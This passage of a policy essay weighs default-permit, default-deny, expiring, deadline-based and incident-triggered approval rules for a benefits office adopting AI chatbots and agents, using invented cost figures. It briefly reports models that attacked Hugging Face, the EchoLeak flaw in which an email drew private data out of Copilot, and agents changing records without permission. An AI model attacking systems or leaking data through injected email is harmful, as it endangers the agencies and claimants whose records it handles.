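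In this example with invented figures, the office expects to use a chatbot on claimants' files for 24 months, and a free two-month review would catch every harmful case. As before, q is 2 percent, L is $5 million and B is $20,000.

- Starting now is worth 0.98 × $20,000 × 24 in benefits minus $100,000 in expected losses, or $370,400.
- Starting after the review is worth 0.98 × $20,000 × 22, or $431,200.

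Waiting two months is worth $60,800 more than starting now, but an official who compares starting now only with never starting sees a gain of $370,400 and approves. If the office could undo nine-tenths of the damage afterward, the expected loss would be only $10,000, and starting now would be worth $29,200 more than waiting.

The value of waiting comes entirely from what the agency learns. If the request sits in a queue and nobody examines the chatbot, the office gives up two months of benefits and starts with the same risk. An agency can also learn by watching others, but if every agency waits for someone else to go first, nobody learns anything. A small trial on a few old files avoids this problem because it produces information while putting little at risk.

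Delay can also do permanent harm. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that, as of 2017, injured veterans waited five to seven years for their disability benefit appeals to be resolved, and that about 7 percent died while waiting. They also cite a finding that 44 percent of SNAP benefit denials were incorrect. A tool that shortened those waits or caught those errors would prevent some of this harm. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a reason for default deny when a tool could leak files, but a reason to move quickly when a tool would get sick claimants an answer in time.

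### Which costs officials feel

The model includes costs to everyone, but the official who decides feels only some of them. In the starting case, default deny avoids $50,000 of expected harm and delays $117,600 of benefits. If another office pays for the review, an official who felt both costs in full would let staff start. But investigators can trace a harmful approval to the official who signed it, while few people notice a delay. An official who feels the expected harm in full but less than about 43 percent of the cost of delay will choose to wait, even though waiting costs the public more.

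Not every refusal is suspect. When L is $50 million, an official who cares only about avoiding blame makes the same decision as one who cares about the public. The distortion matters for tools that are useful and moderately risky, which probably describes most office chatbots.

Blame has the opposite effect once a tool is running. An official who switches off a popular chatbot gets complaints from its users, but gets none for leaving it on until it fails. Blame therefore favors the status quo, which makes default permit as hard to reverse as default deny. The White House has also been pressing agencies since 2025 to adopt AI faster, so some officials may now fear being blamed for holding up a tool more than for approving it.

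An agency can make the harm from delay easier to see by publishing how long each request has waited and which official has it. It could also require a written reason for a refusal, just as an approval requires a signature. Interior's idea of rewarding responsible risk-taking targets the same problem, but a reward has to be fairly large to offset the prospect of a congressional hearing.

### Permit for public data, deny for case files and agents

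An agency can use different defaults in different cases. After seeing how much their system's results varied between tests, Magesh and colleagues recommend that agencies expand their use of a tool in stages instead of making a single yes-or-no decision.

The simplest way to combine the two defaults is to sort uses by what could go wrong. Staff may use a chatbot with public information unless someone objects, but they need approval before giving it a claimant's file or letting it act on its own. The cost model supports this split. If a mistake in summarizing public rules costs a hypothetical $50,000, a review with the starting figures saves $500 and costs $167,600. A mistake with case files may cost millions, and an agent that repeats an error could cause losses on the scale of Michigan's.

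The rule fails when staff put a use in the wrong category. For example, an employee who wants to know what a regulation means might paste a claimant's letter into a public chatbot, disclosing the claimant's information. Products that look alike make such mistakes easier. In the Department for Business and Trade trial, staff had both the licensed Copilot and the more limited Copilot Chat, and many confused the two. Users who were unsure of the rules mostly became too cautious. One recalled hesitating more than necessary for fear that the information might be sensitive. Confusion over categories can therefore lead staff to avoid useful, permitted uses as well as to leak information through forbidden ones.

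Sorting by data also misses harms unrelated to secrecy. A chatbot using only public information can invent an eligibility rule, which a caseworker might then repeat to 50 people. Agencies can reduce this risk by linking answers to the regulations they come from. They can enforce limits on data with software that blocks marked files, but the software would miss a caseworker's typed description of a claimant, which has no marking.

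### Approval that expires

Under provisional approval, staff start using the model at once, the review runs while they work, and the approval lapses on a fixed date unless an official renews it. FedRAMP recommends something similar for its Class A services. The agency gets the benefits immediately and accepts any harm that occurs before the review ends.

To compare this with the two pure defaults, suppose a quarter of the harm that a review could prevent happens during the six provisional months. The other figures come from the starting case, and all are invented. The table shows the expected gain or loss compared with default permit and no review.

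| Loss from one harmful use | Default deny | Provisional approval |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | −$117,600 | −$12,500 |
| $20 million | +$32,400 | +$100,000 |
| $50 million | +$332,400 | +$325,000 |

With these figures, plain default permit is cheapest when L is below about $6.7 million, provisional approval is cheapest from there to about $47 million, and default deny is cheapest above that. This ranking depends on how much of the harm comes early. If a harmful use does all its damage in the first week, as a leak might, provisional approval has no advantage over default permit and still costs $50,000 for the review.

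The most common failure is that the approval never expires in practice. After six months, staff depend on the tool and the official renews the approval to avoid disrupting their work, as FedRAMP did on a larger scale with GCC High. If dependence led the agency to keep half of the harmful tools its review found, provisional approval in the $20 million case would gain only $25,000, less than default deny. An agency can guard against this by keeping the old way of working in use, for example by having some caseworkers go without the tool. Those caseworkers would also serve as the control group that most trials lack.

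An approval can also expire only because nobody has done the review. Staff then lose a sound tool in the middle of their work, and some switch to personal accounts. A fixed expiry date also comes too late if the vendor replaces the model in the second month, so the approval should lapse when the version changes, with a short overlap for testing.

### Approval by deadline

Another rule gives officials a fixed time to decide, after which the request counts as approved. The deadline caps R, and it changes who gets blamed, because an official who does nothing has approved the request.

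American drug regulation worked this way from 1938 to 1962. A company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold.

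Kelsey's case shows the rule's two weaknesses. It protected patients only because one reviewer was stubborn, and the requests for more documents that stopped thalidomide also let a timid official delay anything indefinitely. If officials couldn't stop the clock this way, an overloaded office would approve whatever it hadn't read, and it will be most overloaded when many new models arrive at once. Under a 30-day deadline, every request pending when the six-week government shutdown began in 2025 would have been approved automatically.

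In the model, a two-month deadline that passes without a review is worse than either pure default. The office loses $39,200 in benefits while waiting, and d is zero.

A safer version could send the request to a more senior official when time runs out, with two weeks to decide in writing. Or the deadline could trigger approval only for a limited use, such as ten users working with public data. Automatic approval makes sense where L is small, but in those cases the agency might as well permit the use from the beginning.

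### Automatic suspension after an incident

An automatic suspension stops a tool when a preset condition is met, so no official has to risk complaints by making that decision. The agency decides in advance which events will switch a tool off, such as a confirmed leak, an AI agent changing a record without permission, or an error rate above a set limit on a monthly check.

Suspension limits harm that builds up over time. If an agent files a wrong denial and the office suspends it the same day, one wrong letter goes out instead of thousands. Suspension can't undo the release of records. With B at $20,000, a two-week suspension costs about $10,000, which is less than a long review would cost.

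Its main weakness is detection. If caseworkers seldom notice or report bad summaries, nothing triggers the suspension, and the tool appears safe. The rule can make this worse by penalizing reports. FedRAMP now lets companies first judge whether an incident was "likely" to affect federal data, and a vendor that knows a report will take its product offline across an agency has a reason to decide that it was not. Staff who rely on a tool have a similar reason to fix its mistakes without reporting them. Agencies could weaken these incentives by suspending tools for longer when the vendor or the staff hid the problem.

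A trigger can also be too broad. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a rule suspending any product whose model took part in an attack would have removed GPT-5.6 Sol from every agency using it. The suspension would not have protected those agencies from the attack, and it would have deprived defenders of a tool for reading logs. Triggers should be limited to failures in the agency's own use, or failures elsewhere that would work the same way in its own systems. A flaw like EchoLeak, which let an email draw private data out of Copilot, would qualify for any office that had connected Copilot to its mail.

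An agency also needs to decide in advance who can restart the tool and on what evidence. Otherwise a temporary suspension can become a ban that nobody decided on. An office can suspend only what it can work without, so it should switch off only the function that failed. If an AI agent files a letter wrongly, the office can stop it from filing letters but let it keep drafting them.

### What the benefits office could do

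The caseworker who has waited through all these rules made three requests, and a combination of defaults gives each a different answer.

Staff can start using a chatbot to summarize the public eligibility regulations today, without a review, which would cost far more than it saved. A mistake does little harm as long as the caseworker checks the cited rule before telling a claimant, and the trial of a chatbot for caseworkers suggests a real gain in accuracy. The office should give staff a good approved chatbot for this work.

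An office should wait for an approved service that protects the data before using a model to summarize claimants' files, because a leak can't be undone. The remaining risk is then bad summaries, which the office can test for and correct, so provisional approval suits this use. Twenty caseworkers might use the tool for six months while twenty similar colleagues work without it. Reviewers would check a random sample of both groups' decisions against the files. The approval would lapse after six months, or earlier if the vendor changed the model. The Colorado result suggests the tool might save nothing, in which case the office should let the approval lapse even if everyone likes it.

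If the responsible official hasn't ruled on the file request within 60 days, the request should go to the agency's deputy head with the reasons for the delay. It should not take effect automatically, because a missed deadline is not evidence of whether the service is safe.

The office should keep its bar on letting an agent draft and file denials. It could permit the drafting after it had approved the file summaries, with a caseworker deciding each claim and sending each letter. Before it allowed any filing, it could run the agent on old claims and compare its letters with the final decisions of examiners and appeal judges. The agent might then start by filing one type of letter that is easy to reverse, such as a request for a missing document, and filing would switch off automatically after one letter went to the wrong person. Denials would come last, if at all, because a claimant who wrongly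 loses rent money may be evicted before an appeal corrects the mistake.
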